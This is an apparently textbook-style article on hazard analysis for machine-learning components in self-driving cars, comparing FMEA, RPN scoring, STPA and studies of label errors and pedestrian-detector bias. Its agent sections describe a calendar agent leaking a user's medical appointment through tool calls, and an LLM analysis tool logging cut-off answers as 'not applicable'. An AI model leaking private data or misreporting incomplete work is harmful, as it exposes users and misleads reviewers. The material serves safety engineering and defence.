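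One of the mitigations for wrong labels is to keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above "X". This is actually a requirement, and it doesn't give a value for X. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) calculates one from a safety target for the whole vehicle, using HAZOP and quantitative fault trees, which break an accident down into combinations of causes with probabilities. The safety target could come from a comparison with average human performance.

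### Two kinds of failure mode for a detector

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from functions. Analysts divide an item or process into elements, list how each element could fail to perform its function, and work out the effects locally and on the whole item or process. IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018) covers hardware, software and processes, including human actions.

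Analysts can apply the method either to a learned component's outputs or to the process that produced the component. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) applies it to outputs, where each failure mode is a confusion between signs in some driving situation, such as reading a 60 km/h limit as 120. The ratings show which confusions are most dangerous. This helps a team decide which mistakes to prevent, but it doesn't help them find where in development those mistakes come from.

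A process FMEA treats training as a production line and the model as the product. The text of TR 5469 published by the Bureau of Indian Standards suggests using one to find and eliminate sources of bias and limitation in offline training, which ends before release. It also mentions a related technique, classification FMEA, for outputs.

TR 5469 also recommends fault models, which are simplified lists of what can go wrong with an element. In these lists, one fault stands for many real effects that lead to similar errors. Analysts can use guide words to find the faults and then apply the model to every element. For machine learning, they should consider the datasets, the model, the learning process, and the connection between the ML lifecycle and the safety lifecycle.

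According to the committee, applying the fault model to every element ensures completeness at the model's level of abstraction, but the analysis can still miss faults that the model leaves out. For example, if the fault model for labels lists only "missing" and "wrong name", a team can check every batch of pictures for both and still overlook boxes that are too small.

### The ML FMEA and its eleven steps

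TR 5469 does not show what a process FMEA for training looks like. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, provides a method and a free template for one. Most of the group work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and Seifert works at the certifier TÜV Rheinland. They presented the paper at an engineering congress in April 2025.

They divide development into eleven steps:

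1. Collect data requests
2. Collect data
3. Ingest data, which means bringing it together in one place
4. Validate data
5. Preprocess data
6. Train model
7. Tune model
8. Analyse model
9. Deploy model
10. Validate model
11. Analyse model feedback

The template already contains the steps, possible failure modes of the model, causes in the pipeline, and a best practice or control for each cause. The project team adds the effect on the larger system, three ratings, recommended actions and the name of whoever is responsible. A guide word accompanies each cause. In the rows for "Preprocess Data", all three causes lead to the same failure mode, insufficient preprocessing:

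| Guide word | Cause | Best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Standardise data cleaning |
| Incorrect | Wrong normalisation or scaling distorts relationships in the data | Automate feature engineering |
| Too little | Inadequate feature engineering makes the model perform worse | Document transformations |

Normalisation brings values into a common range, and feature engineering calculates useful inputs from raw data. Suppose a preprocessing script shrinks each picture so much that a distant stop sign covers only four pixels. The guide word "too little" helps an analyst notice this by prompting them to ask whether enough detail remains.

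The best practices fit their causes less well. Standard cleaning procedures do help with missing values, but automating feature engineering will not correct a wrong scale and may repeat it in every picture. Documenting the script does not restore the lost pixels, although it would help an engineer trace the loss later. The template also pairs the wrong choice of algorithm with automated tuning, though tuning an unsuitable algorithm may achieve little. In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), an online presentation two months after the congress, Schmitt gave better remedies for that cause: understanding the problem, documenting the data, and comparing several kinds of model.

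A team should therefore treat the practices in the right-hand column as suggestions. It is safer to check whether each practice prevents the cause, detects it or only records it.

### From a template to applications

The eleven steps do not include labelling, which is a serious omission for a stop-sign detector. Schmitt and colleagues mention label cleaning only under preprocessing, as a medical example.

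The pipeline also begins with data requests, and by then the team should already know what the component has to do and what harm it could cause. At the Torc event, the presenters stressed that the method does not replace hazard analysis and risk assessment, and that using it alone would be a problem for a safety assessor. They said only that going through each step with experts can reveal some unknown hazards.

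The 2025 paper reports no application and leaves a proof of concept to future work. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) follows up with examples from an automated vehicle and a humanoid robot. It adds a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing system-level hazards, and a new Step 5 for constructing the ground truth, the answers a model learns from. For a robot that learns by trial and error, Step 5 covers the reward signal instead.

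Both additions close gaps that matter for the stop sign. With Step Zero, the team has to write down "car enters junction without stopping" before it requests any pictures. The ground-truth step lets the team record the skipped faint signs in the table. Use on real projects led to changes in the method, which is encouraging. Schmitt and colleagues call the result proven, but they present the vehicle and the robot as illustrations, which cannot show how many hazards a team would have missed without the table.

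### What a risk priority number hides

The three ratings in a process FMEA usually run from 1 to 10. Severity rates the effect, and occurrence rates how often the cause arises. Detection rates the checks, with 10 meaning that they will almost certainly miss the problem. The product of the three is the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Here are two illustrative rows from the stop-sign project:

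| | Labellers skip faint signs | Model loads slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Car passes a stop sign and may kill a cyclist | Automated driving becomes available a minute late |
| Severity | 10 | 5 |
| Occurrence | 3 | 6 |
| Detection | 4 | 4 |
| RPN | 120 | 120 |

The equal scores put a possible death on the same level as a short wait. Such ties are not rare. Of the 1,000 combinations of ratings, 24 give an RPN of 120, and their severities range from 2 to 10. In an even starker example from Quality Digest, a defect that can kill the customer (10 × 8 × 3) scores the same as a minor annoyance that hardly anyone catches before delivery (3 × 8 × 10).

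The arithmetic is also questionable because the ratings are ranks. An occurrence rating of 6 does not mean that a failure happens twice as often as one rated 3, so halving a rating does not halve the risk, although it halves the RPN.

Thresholds make this problem worse. Suppose a company requires action only when the RPN is above 100. If the team adds a spot check of labels and lowers the detection rating from 4 to 2, the RPN for skipped signs falls to 60. The company would then work on the loading time and leave the labelling instructions unchanged.

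Car manufacturers have long known about these problems. In the fourth edition of its FMEA manual, AIAG (2008), an American car industry group, advised against using the RPN as the main measure of risk and against setting thresholds for it. Quality Digest describes an older practice in which a severity of 9 or 10 required attention whatever the RPN.

In April 2019, AIAG and the German car industry association VDA dropped the RPN from their joint handbook. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)* explains that teams now look up their ratings for severity, occurrence and detection in a table to find an action priority. The table gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection. Teams must find a suitable action or improve their controls if the priority is high, and should do so if it is medium. SAE International (2021) added action priorities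 to its own FMEA standard. IEC's 2018 standard included other ways to calculate an RPN, as well as a criticality matrix.

The ML FMEA still used the RPN in 2025. In 2026, Schmitt and colleagues introduced severity, occurrence and detection criteria for machine learning, because the usual criteria had proved ambiguous when applied to model development.

Training pipelines have a more basic problem that changing the formula does not solve. As Schmitt explained at the Torc event, severity ratings come from the analysis of the whole system. Every cause of a missed stop sign therefore gets the same severity rating as hitting a cyclist, whether the cause is a skipped label, a bad loss function or a test set without fog. The order of these rows then depends only on their occurrence and detection ratings. Some causes have been measured, but a team without measurements has to guess how often labellers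 skip signs and how often its checks would catch the mistake. Action priorities have the same weakness, since a row with a fatal outcome can still get a low priority if both guesses are optimistic enough.

### AI-FMEA and failures in operation

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose a table without an RPN. Their AI-FMEA has twelve failure modes, and instead of ratings it has a column for signals that a failure is under way. These are three of the rows, slightly shortened:

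| Failure mode | Typical causes | Detection signals | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | New users, sensors, policies or document collections | Errors on fixed test cases | Monitoring, targeted re-evaluation |
| Overconfidence | Mismatched training objective, weak estimates of uncertainty | Wrong outputs with high confidence | Calibration, handing doubtful cases to a person |
| Unsafe action | Ambiguous instructions, excess permissions, no way to undo | Attempts at destructive commands | Fewer permissions, independent check before acting |

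Each of the twelve failure modes belongs to one or more of four levels: technical components, the loop in which a system senses and acts, the system's conduct, and the network or organisation around it. The upper levels apply mainly to AI agents, which use software tools and carry out tasks by themselves. In one failure mode, agents lose important facts when they pass work to one another.

The levels help with failures that have no single faulty part. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. None of the three seems to have failed on its own. An analyst who examined only the language model would find a fluent summary of the document it received.

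For the stop-sign detector, drift, overconfidence and brittleness to small changes in the input are useful rows. Much of the rest of the table does not apply. The table cannot replace a process FMEA, because it starts from failures observable in a finished system. Pan and colleagues discuss noisy labels as a cause in their text, but the table has no row for labelling.

They treat incidents more strictly than is common with occurrence ratings. An accident report can reveal a cause and so justify a new row, but it can't justify a rate unless the team also knows the exposure, such as the miles driven or the number of tasks. For example, a team that counts eleven missed signs in a week can't calculate a miss rate without knowing how many signs the vehicles passed.

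Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. These are real quantities, unlike the ranks in an RPN, but their product can still give a rare, severe violation the same score as a common, mild one. A violation with a severity of 1 in one of 100 tasks and a violation with a severity of 100 in one of 10,000 tasks both score 0.01. They note that most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. An average is least informative in that situation, so a team should report the worst outcomes separately.

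### Six causes of a missed sign, four methods

The six AI hazards from the first stop-sign table serve as a small test of the published materials. "Partly" means an entry is general enough to include the cause but does not describe it.

| Cause | AI Hazard Management | HILLS | ML FMEA (2025) | AI-FMEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD does not mention fog | Yes: inadequate ODD | No scoping node | Partly: incomplete data request | No row |
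| Labellers skip faint signs | Yes: wrong labels | Yes: labelling node | No labelling step | No row |
| Loss function penalises false alarms too heavily | Partly: poor model design | Partly: wrong setting | Partly: poor configuration | Partly: mismatched objective |
| All test pictures come from clear days | Partly: operational data differ | No testing node | Yes: unrepresentative test set | No row |
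| Production camera has less contrast | Partly: operational data differ | Partly: deployment node | Partly: integration failure | Yes: new sensor |
| Nobody reviews missed signs | No: only drift | No monitoring node | Yes: lack of feedback | No row |

Six causes from one example are too few to rank the methods, and a team using HILLS can add nodes for scoping, testing and monitoring. But the pattern matches what each method starts from. The checklist is strongest on data and scoping, the ML FMEA on testing and feedback, and AI-FMEA on what changes in operation. Guide words give the most detail about a single activity, if the team has made it a node. A team that followed the eleven steps and also applied guide words to labelling would have a prompt for every cause in the table.

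A prompt such as "unrepresentative test set" leads the team to consider fog only if somebody in the meeting thinks of the weather. All four methods are also poor at finding hazards that come from misunderstandings between a driver and a car that each behave as expected. STPA is better suited to these because it examines commands and feedback.

Burton recommends that analysts work forwards from a model's known weaknesses to possible violations of a safety goal, as in an FMEA, and backwards from failures discovered during validation to their causes. The signs that the army shuttle missed in fog would be a good place to start working backwards. At the Torc event, Pennar warned against settling for the kind of explanation that seems obvious here, that the training data contained too few foggy pictures, because the pictures may be adequate and the labels systematically wrong. If labellers have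 been skipping faint signs, training on another 10,000 foggy pictures labelled in the same way will make the detector miss those signs more consistently.

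## Tracing unsafe control through development and use

A skipped label is a mistake at one step, so a process FMEA can include a row for it. But a car can also miss stop signs after every team has done its work correctly. Suppose the field team sends the data team a report on missed signs every quarter, as agreed. Meanwhile, the training team retrains the detector for a new camera. The test team runs the agreed test set, which contains little fog, and the new version scores higher than the old one. The release manager sees the score and approves the new detector, which still misses signs in fog.

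System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) introduces it with accidents in which no component failed, including the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's software was meant to shut down the engines when sensors in the legs signalled touchdown, but the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them. The developers had started the software early to spread the processor's load, so it was already running when the legs unfolded, and the false signals led it to shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

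### The four steps of STPA

1. **Losses and hazards.** Analysts list the losses that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as deaths or damaged property. They then list the system hazards, such as "car enters junction without stopping", that lead to a loss in the worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas advise having no more than about seven to ten hazards.
2. **Control structure.** Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. Arrows pointing down are control actions, such as commands and approvals, and arrows pointing up are feedback. Each controller has rules for deciding and a process model, its picture of the thing it controls. In an MIT introduction to STPA, Thomas (2024) explains the lander's crash by a wrong process model, in which the spacecraft was already on the ground.
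3. **Unsafe control actions.** Analysts ask of each control action when it would be hazardous not to give it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Each answer has to include the context, since braking is dangerous during an aircraft's takeoff but necessary after landing.
4. **Loss scenarios.** Analysts work out why a controller might give an unsafe command, for example because feedback is missing. They also look for reasons why a correct command might have no effect.

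Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe control action as provably complete. That completeness covers only the control actions in the diagram, so analysts can still miss a hazard if they leave out a controller. Analysts also have to keep an unsafe control action in the table when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work in the worst case. The stored map of stop signs is therefore no reason to remove any rows.

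### A release approved without the field reports

In the release example, the controlled process is development itself. The loss is a death or injury, and the hazard is a car that enters a junction with a stop sign without stopping. A small control structure might look like this:

| Controller | Control action | Controlled process | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release manager | Approve or block a new version | Detector development | Score on the agreed test set |
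| Data team | Order and label pictures | The dataset | Number of pictures; quarterly field report |
| Field team | Restrict automated driving | Cars in service | Missed signs, with place and weather |

The table already shows the gap: the person who can block a release doesn't receive the field reports. Analysts then apply the four types to the release manager's decisions:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
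|---|---|
| Not given | The manager does not approve a version that corrects the fog problem while cars with the old version are driving in fog |
| Given wrongly | The manager approves a version that misses signs in fog for cars that will drive in fog |
| Wrong time or order | The manager approves a version before the field team has reviewed the latest missed signs |
| Wrong duration | The manager ends a limited trial before any of the cars has met fog |

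The last row concerns a trial because approval is a single act without a duration. For the second row, the team might find these loss scenarios:

- **Missing feedback.** The field report goes only to the data team, so the manager judges the detector by its score.
- **Late feedback.** The company adds the manager to the mailing list, but reports are quarterly and releases monthly. Three versions can go out between two reports.
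- **Misleading feedback.** The test set has 10,000 signs, 200 of them in fog. The new version finds 96% of the clear signs instead of 95%, but only 60% of the fogged ones instead of 80%. Its overall score rises from 94.7% to 95.3% while its misses in fog double.
- **A correct command without effect.** The manager blocks the version, but the update server has already sent it to some of the cars.

The team can write requirements from these scenarios. For example, the manager shall not approve a version until the field team has confirmed that the test set covers the conditions in its latest reports, with a separate score for each condition. Collecting more foggy pictures would help with this release but wouldn't close the gap, so the next problem might come from another condition, such as low sun.

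The 2025 ML FMEA template has an entry for lack of feedback from the field. This company could have marked it as controlled because the field team reviews missed signs, but the problem is where the reports go afterwards.

### PHASE and its three case studies

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, examined how much of STPA has to change for AI systems. They applied it to three cases:

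| System | Type of model | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in preterm infants | Linear regression | A clinician, who makes the final decision |
| Insulin dosing in an artificial pancreas | Reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards | The device, without a person |
| Pictures for film storyboards | Transformer-based image generator | An artist, who chooses among the pictures |

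Rismani and colleagues drew three control diagrams for each of three systems, covering different parts of development and use. They made few changes to the four steps, mainly extending the losses well beyond safety. Of the 14 losses they list, two involve death or injury, seven involve performance or money, and five involve social harms such as a loss of privacy or diversity. Engineers may not think of social harms by themselves, so Rismani and colleagues recommend starting from published lists of harms, regulations and consultation with the people affected. Their PHASE guideline, written for analysts without training in system safety, includes this advice along with possible system boundaries and example hazards.

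The model itself was harder to fit into a diagram. Developers choose its architecture and data, but they don't control what it learns and may not understand it. This makes a boundary drawn around the model alone less useful. In the release example, STPA helps explain why nobody acted on the fog reports, but not why the network gives fogged signs low scores. *RL-STPA* (2026) separately adapts the method for reinforcement learning, on the grounds that the original steps fit engineered components better than trained control policies.

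The unsafe control actions in these cases were of three kinds. The first was malfunctions, such as a pump releasing too little insulin. The second was poor design decisions or misuse. For example, the sepsis team could choose input variables that already reflect a clinician's suspicion of sepsis. The model could then look accurate in tests but be of little use on the ward, where it is meant to give a warning before anyone suspects the illness. The third was poor coordination, such as developers receiving the wrong safety requirements or having no time to implement them before launch.

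Missing feedback between teams was a cause in all three cases. Model developers often use a dataset that another group prepared and have no established way to report problems to that group.

Rismani and colleagues evaluated their work mainly by reflecting on their own experience of the analysis. The lead author carried out the analyses, the co-authors reviewed them, and the team checked the findings against published research and with subject experts. Four graduate students tried a draft of the guideline, which led to clearer wording. The team concluded that STPA applies readily to AI, and that PHASE helps analysts examine whole systems, include social factors, trace responsibility and follow changes over time. These checks show that people can use the guideline, but not that a second team would find the same hazards or that either team would find more hazards than it would with another method.

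### STPA and FMEA on the same image generator

An earlier study, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), allows a limited comparison of FMEA and STPA. It applied both to an image generator for artists, after interviews with eight industry experts and workshops with 15 artists.

| Part of the system | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
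| Combining the generator with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence and don't show that the methods are equally thorough. The lists were deliberately incomplete. In the first part, the STPA covered four of six control actions, and in the last part, the FMEA covered three of seven steps. One person also led all six analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the next.

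With each method, the analysts found that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, including words from particular social groups. They found only with STPA that the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late.

The FMEA missed this delay because its rows followed six filtering steps, which didn't include the handover between the teams. An FMEA with a step called "receive filtering requirements" would probably have included it. STPA has an advantage here because it requires analysts to draw the connections between teams before looking for problems.

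### Rules for agents that use software tools

In a language-model agent, a language model decides which software tools to call and in what order. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses an adapted version of STPA to derive safety requirements for these calls. Its example is a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. The agent's three tools list events, change an event and send an email.

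A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. Each tool works as intended, but the combination reveals private medical information.

Doshi and colleagues start from what stakeholders value and work towards rules that software can check:

| | The user | Other people at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
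| Value | Privacy | Timely news |
| Loss | Private information leaks | They learn of a change too late |
| Requirement | Emails contain only essential details unless the user authorises more | The agent promptly notifies everyone of a change |
| Specification | Each email excludes data private to its recipient | One email to every attendee directly follows each call to the update tool |

A model can misinterpret a requirement such as "only essential details". Doshi and colleagues therefore want software outside the agent to intercept every tool call and check it against the specifications. Depending on the rule, this software would block the call, allow it, require a different call or ask the user. It would need labels that identify private data and describe what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues propose making these labels compulsory in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting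 agents to tools.

They tested a mathematical model of the design with Alloy, a program that searches for rule violations in every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found a leak in the model without the rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. The software to intercept real calls had not yet been built, and it would depend on correct labels. If someone labelled the clinic appointment "public", the agent could still email it to colleagues.

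This version of STPA goes from losses to requirements without using a control diagram or the four types of unsafe control action. Including the types might have exposed a flaw in the notification rule, which requires an email after every call to the update tool, even one that fails. People could therefore be told about a change that never happened. The method is also limited to agents with a narrow task, because precise requirements are difficult to write for general-purpose agents.

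### Language models as hazard analysts

A large control structure can produce hundreds of table cells, so researchers have tried using language models for the analysis. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA on their own and found weaknesses in both. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, propose using language models to support the analysis, and say the analysis should cover controls outside the ML model, such as human oversight and changes to the user interface.

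Such an analysis is hard to score without an answer key. According to *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), no structured dataset of STPA results exists. The paper also notes that a single automatic check can reject correct answers, so it uses several independent checks to reduce this risk.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies, so it can't silently skip a type.

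They ran the tool with five models, all now dated, on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. With the same instructions, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. No safety engineers analysed the same systems for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 183 were useful or what the shorter lists left out.

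Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself. The hazards included a model call that nobody logs, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report that goes out with unresolved errors. The work led to 21 rules for writing an analysis and eight for the machinery around it, such as keeping logs. They measured two things:

- **Behaviour.** They wrote 20 requests meant to provoke mistakes, such as inventing a safety standard. On a scale from 0 to 2, the mean safety score rose from 1.03 without rules to 1.85 with the 21 writing rules. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest gave 1.05.
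- **Recovery of the rules.** When the tool analysed its own description, a keyword search found all eight machinery rules in the output of a stronger pair of models, but only three in that of a weaker pair. An earlier result, that a fuller set of rules made the weaker pair find more of the eight, did not survive a repeat. The pair found six with no rules at all.

The behaviour scores measure how well the tool follows its authors' idea of good practice, not how well it finds the hazards of a real machine. Tetteh and colleagues still want a qualified reviewer to look for missing failure modes and wrong severities. Automatic checks can flag vague wording and unfamiliar standards, but they can't replace knowledge of the machine. In one set of runs, the tool recorded eight cut-off answers as "not applicable", with a note for auditors. A reviewer who read only the table could mistake those entries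 for considered judgements.

Reviewers also need to check the control structure before they read the table. If that structure leaves out the field team, the software creates no slots for the team, and the table still looks complete. The tool's output also omits the list of loss scenarios, where the missing fog reports would appear, and goes straight from unsafe control actions to constraints.

### Cost, dependence on the analyst and ranking

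Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA took much less time and money than traditional methods and found every causal scenario they found, plus many more. The image generator study doesn't support the claim about time, since Rismani and colleagues needed 10 to 12 hours for each analysis with either method. STPA also requires scarce skills. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) recommends an expert facilitator, who typically needs years of experience leading large projects.

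Their report for the US Federal Aviation Administration contains the best evidence that the expense can be worthwhile. Specialists from five aviation and space organisations learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed with standard methods. The organisers then compared both sets of results with safety problems that had occurred in operation, which neither group knew about beforehand. The specialists had found real flaws that the other teams had missed. But the conclusions rest largely on surveys of the participants, the project did not include a full certification, and Thomas is a co-author of the handbook.

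The results also depend on who draws the diagram. Thomas and Van Houdt reply that every safety analysis depends on the competence of the people doing it, which is true of FMEA as well. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a formal structure for loss scenarios to guide beginners and help reviewers find gaps. This helps with the last step, but not if the control structure is wrong from the start. A company could have two groups draw the diagram separately and compare the two versions. Even then, arrows for control and feedback represent joint decisions and social influence poorly, as Rismani and colleagues acknowledge.

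The third objection is that basic STPA doesn't rank risks by likelihood. Leveson and Thomas consider probabilities unsuitable for software and people, and give an example of a hardware estimate that was badly wrong. A manufacturer calculated that cells in an aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses each leads to. A guide from the Finnish research institute VTT treats prioritisation as an extension of the basic method.

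Ranking scenarios by loss, like rating severity in an FMEA, can't distinguish between causes of the same missed stop, so the team still has to decide which scenario to fix first. It can reasonably prefer measures that address several scenarios. Requiring the field team's confirmation before each approval, with a separate score for fog, addresses missing, late and misleading feedback, but the update server needs its own fix.

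## Hazards that enter before release

Hazard tables list causes such as skipped labels and unsuitable test sets, but they rarely show how common these causes are. Researchers have measured several of them, mostly with publicly available datasets and detectors. A carmaker's own data may be better or worse. Most studies are about pedestrians rather than road signs, but the same causes can affect a stop-sign detector.

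### Scoping: metrics that leave out the danger

During scoping, a team can choose a metric that hides the failures that matter most. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a hypothetical example. A car's detector misses light-skinned people in one of 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people in two of 100 million, and the limit for each group is one in 100 million. The detector exceeds the limit for dark-skinned people. But if they make up 30% of the people in a combined test, the overall rate is 0.6 in 100 million, and the detector passes. The remedy is to test each group separately, using the mix of situations in which cars meet that group.

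Abbaspour and colleagues include a similar rule in the nine requirements for their hands-off motorway feature. Accuracy may not differ by more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads. A component that performs equally badly everywhere would satisfy this rule, so the rule has to be combined with a limit on errors.

Metrics can also exclude people. Researchers who compare pedestrian detectors often use a "reasonable subset" of pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall in the image and mostly visible. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) followed this convention in *Bias Behind the Wheel* because people can reliably judge a pedestrian's age and gender only in such images. That makes sense for their study, but a carmaker that used the same subset to approve a detector would not test it on people who step out from between parked cars.

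In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues measured how much such an exclusion can hide. They ran eight detectors on 34,720 pictures from 31 European cities, containing 194,909 pedestrians. Labels marked 17 points on each body, such as ankles, elbows and eyes, and whether each point was visible. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22% of pedestrians on average. A hidden point on the lower body raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head.

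If a team evaluates a pedestrian detector with a metric that excludes partly hidden people, a car using that detector could fail to brake for someone whose legs are behind a parked car. The team can prevent this during scoping by comparing the metric's exclusions with the hazard log. If the log mentions people between parked cars, the metric has to count them. The team also has to specify the metric's threshold. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised it from 0.25 to 0.75, the miss rate of a small version of YOLOv12 rose from 20% to 62%.

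An incomplete ODD, such as one that omits fog, instead leaves a gap in the data.

### Missing conditions: fog, snow and night

Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 pictures from four public datasets. They wanted to compare weather conditions, but the datasets had too few pictures of fog and snow to show how well the detectors worked in either. Even rain was scarce, with 277 rainy pictures against 3,800 without rain.

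There were enough night pictures for a comparison. These are the average shares of adults that the detectors missed, calculated from the results for each detector:

| Type of detector | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Four general object detectors | 8% | 13% |
| Four specialised pedestrian detectors | 29% | 63% |

A lack of night pictures in training could plausibly explain the specialised detectors' poor results. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used versions of three of them trained on CityPersons, which Li and colleagues describe as entirely daytime. If Li and colleagues used similar versions, these detectors had little chance to learn what pedestrians look like at night. However, the two groups of detectors also differ in design, and many of the night pictures come from a different dataset, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause.

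A team can find such gaps during data collection by counting the pictures for each condition in the ODD, which is how Hawkins found the shortage of heavy rain in the road-sign data. Some pictures of each condition may still not be enough, because common cases influence training more. A thousand foggy pictures may have little effect among a million clear ones.

### Missing and misplaced boxes

Label errors are common even in well-known datasets. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, relabelled the pedestrians in 7,481 street pictures from KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. Several people searched each picture for pedestrians, and at least 11 people then judged whether each bounding box contained one. They found that at least 18% of the original pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate.

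A follow-up, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), covered more kinds of object and three more datasets. It counted label errors in two ways. The loose count includes every object that its annotators considered more likely than not to belong to its class. The strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall, with a probability of at least 80%. The percentages are relative to the number of original labels:

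| Dataset | Missing boxes, loose count | Missing boxes, strict count | Misplaced boxes, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 44.1% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 11.6% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.1% |

The 57.4% for KITTI overstates how careless its labellers were, because they deliberately marked some areas as "don't care" and left the objects there without boxes. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing boxes are the main type of error in all four datasets, but this is true only of the loose count. In the strict count, misplaced boxes are more common than missing ones in three of the four. Wrong class names are rare in both counts.

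The small objects in the loose count still matter for a stop-sign detector, because a sign 80 metres away looks small and the car needs to recognise it early. Misplaced boxes matter because the car may use a box's size to judge how far away the sign is.

Missing labels do harm in testing as well as in training, because a detector that misses an unlabelled sign isn't marked wrong. Suppose a test set shows 1,000 signs and the labellers skipped the 100 faintest. If the detector finds 855 of the 900 labelled signs and 30 of the unlabelled ones, it scores 95% but has found only 88.5% of all the signs.

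In the 2026 study, correcting the labels changed the detectors' scores but left their ranking largely the same. Flawed labels may therefore be good enough for choosing the best of several models, but it is risky to rely on them to show that a model meets a fixed threshold such as 95%.

A team can catch these errors during labelling if a second person searches the whole picture again, because checking only the existing boxes cannot reveal a missing one. Searching again takes a lot of work. The 2025 procedure took almost four minutes per box, or about 635 hours for 10,000 signs. Software that looks for suspicious labels takes less work, but even the best methods in that study missed up to 66% of the errors.

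Repeated searches also miss objects. When experts reviewed a sample of the relabelled KITTI pictures, 11.6% of visible objects still had no box, down from 41.5% before relabelling. Annotators can also accept the software's suggested class too readily, although this effect was weak or absent in KITTI. A company that lets a model draft its labels should therefore have people label some pictures without seeing the drafts.

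### Children, women at night and side views

Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), an early audit, found that the detectors of the time were clearly worse at detecting children. Li and colleagues confirmed this with newer detectors and 20,115 pedestrians whose age group they had labelled. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Children were missed significantly more often in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

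This difference barely shows in the overall miss rate, because only 591 of the labelled pedestrians, about 3%, were children. Weighting the two averages by group size gives an overall miss rate of 24.3%, half a percentage point above the rate for adults.

The average differences by gender and skin tone were small, at 1.2 and 0.4 percentage points. But at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, while by day the two rates were nearly equal. A team that checked gender and lighting separately would not see that the gender gap widens at night.

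It is unclear why the detectors miss so many children. The test pictures included few children, but that does not prove the training data did too. Children are also shorter, and Li and colleagues found that undetected pedestrians of all ages tended to have smaller boxes. If size is the main reason, a sharper camera might help more than extra training pictures of children. Comparing children and adults with boxes of equal height would help separate the two explanations.

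Khoshkdahan and colleagues made a similar check in their study of posture, which tested both older and newer detectors. On average, the detectors' miss rate for pedestrians seen from the side was 6.3 percentage points higher than for those seen from behind and 3.0 points higher than for those seen from the front. The differences remained when the researchers included only pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall. This weakness is dangerous because a person seen from the side is often crossing the road.

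Rarity does not explain all of these differences. Three-quarters of the pedestrians had straight arms, yet the detectors missed them more often than those with bent arms. Views from behind were the least common but had the lowest miss rate. A team that only collects more pictures of the rarest groups may leave the largest differences unchanged.

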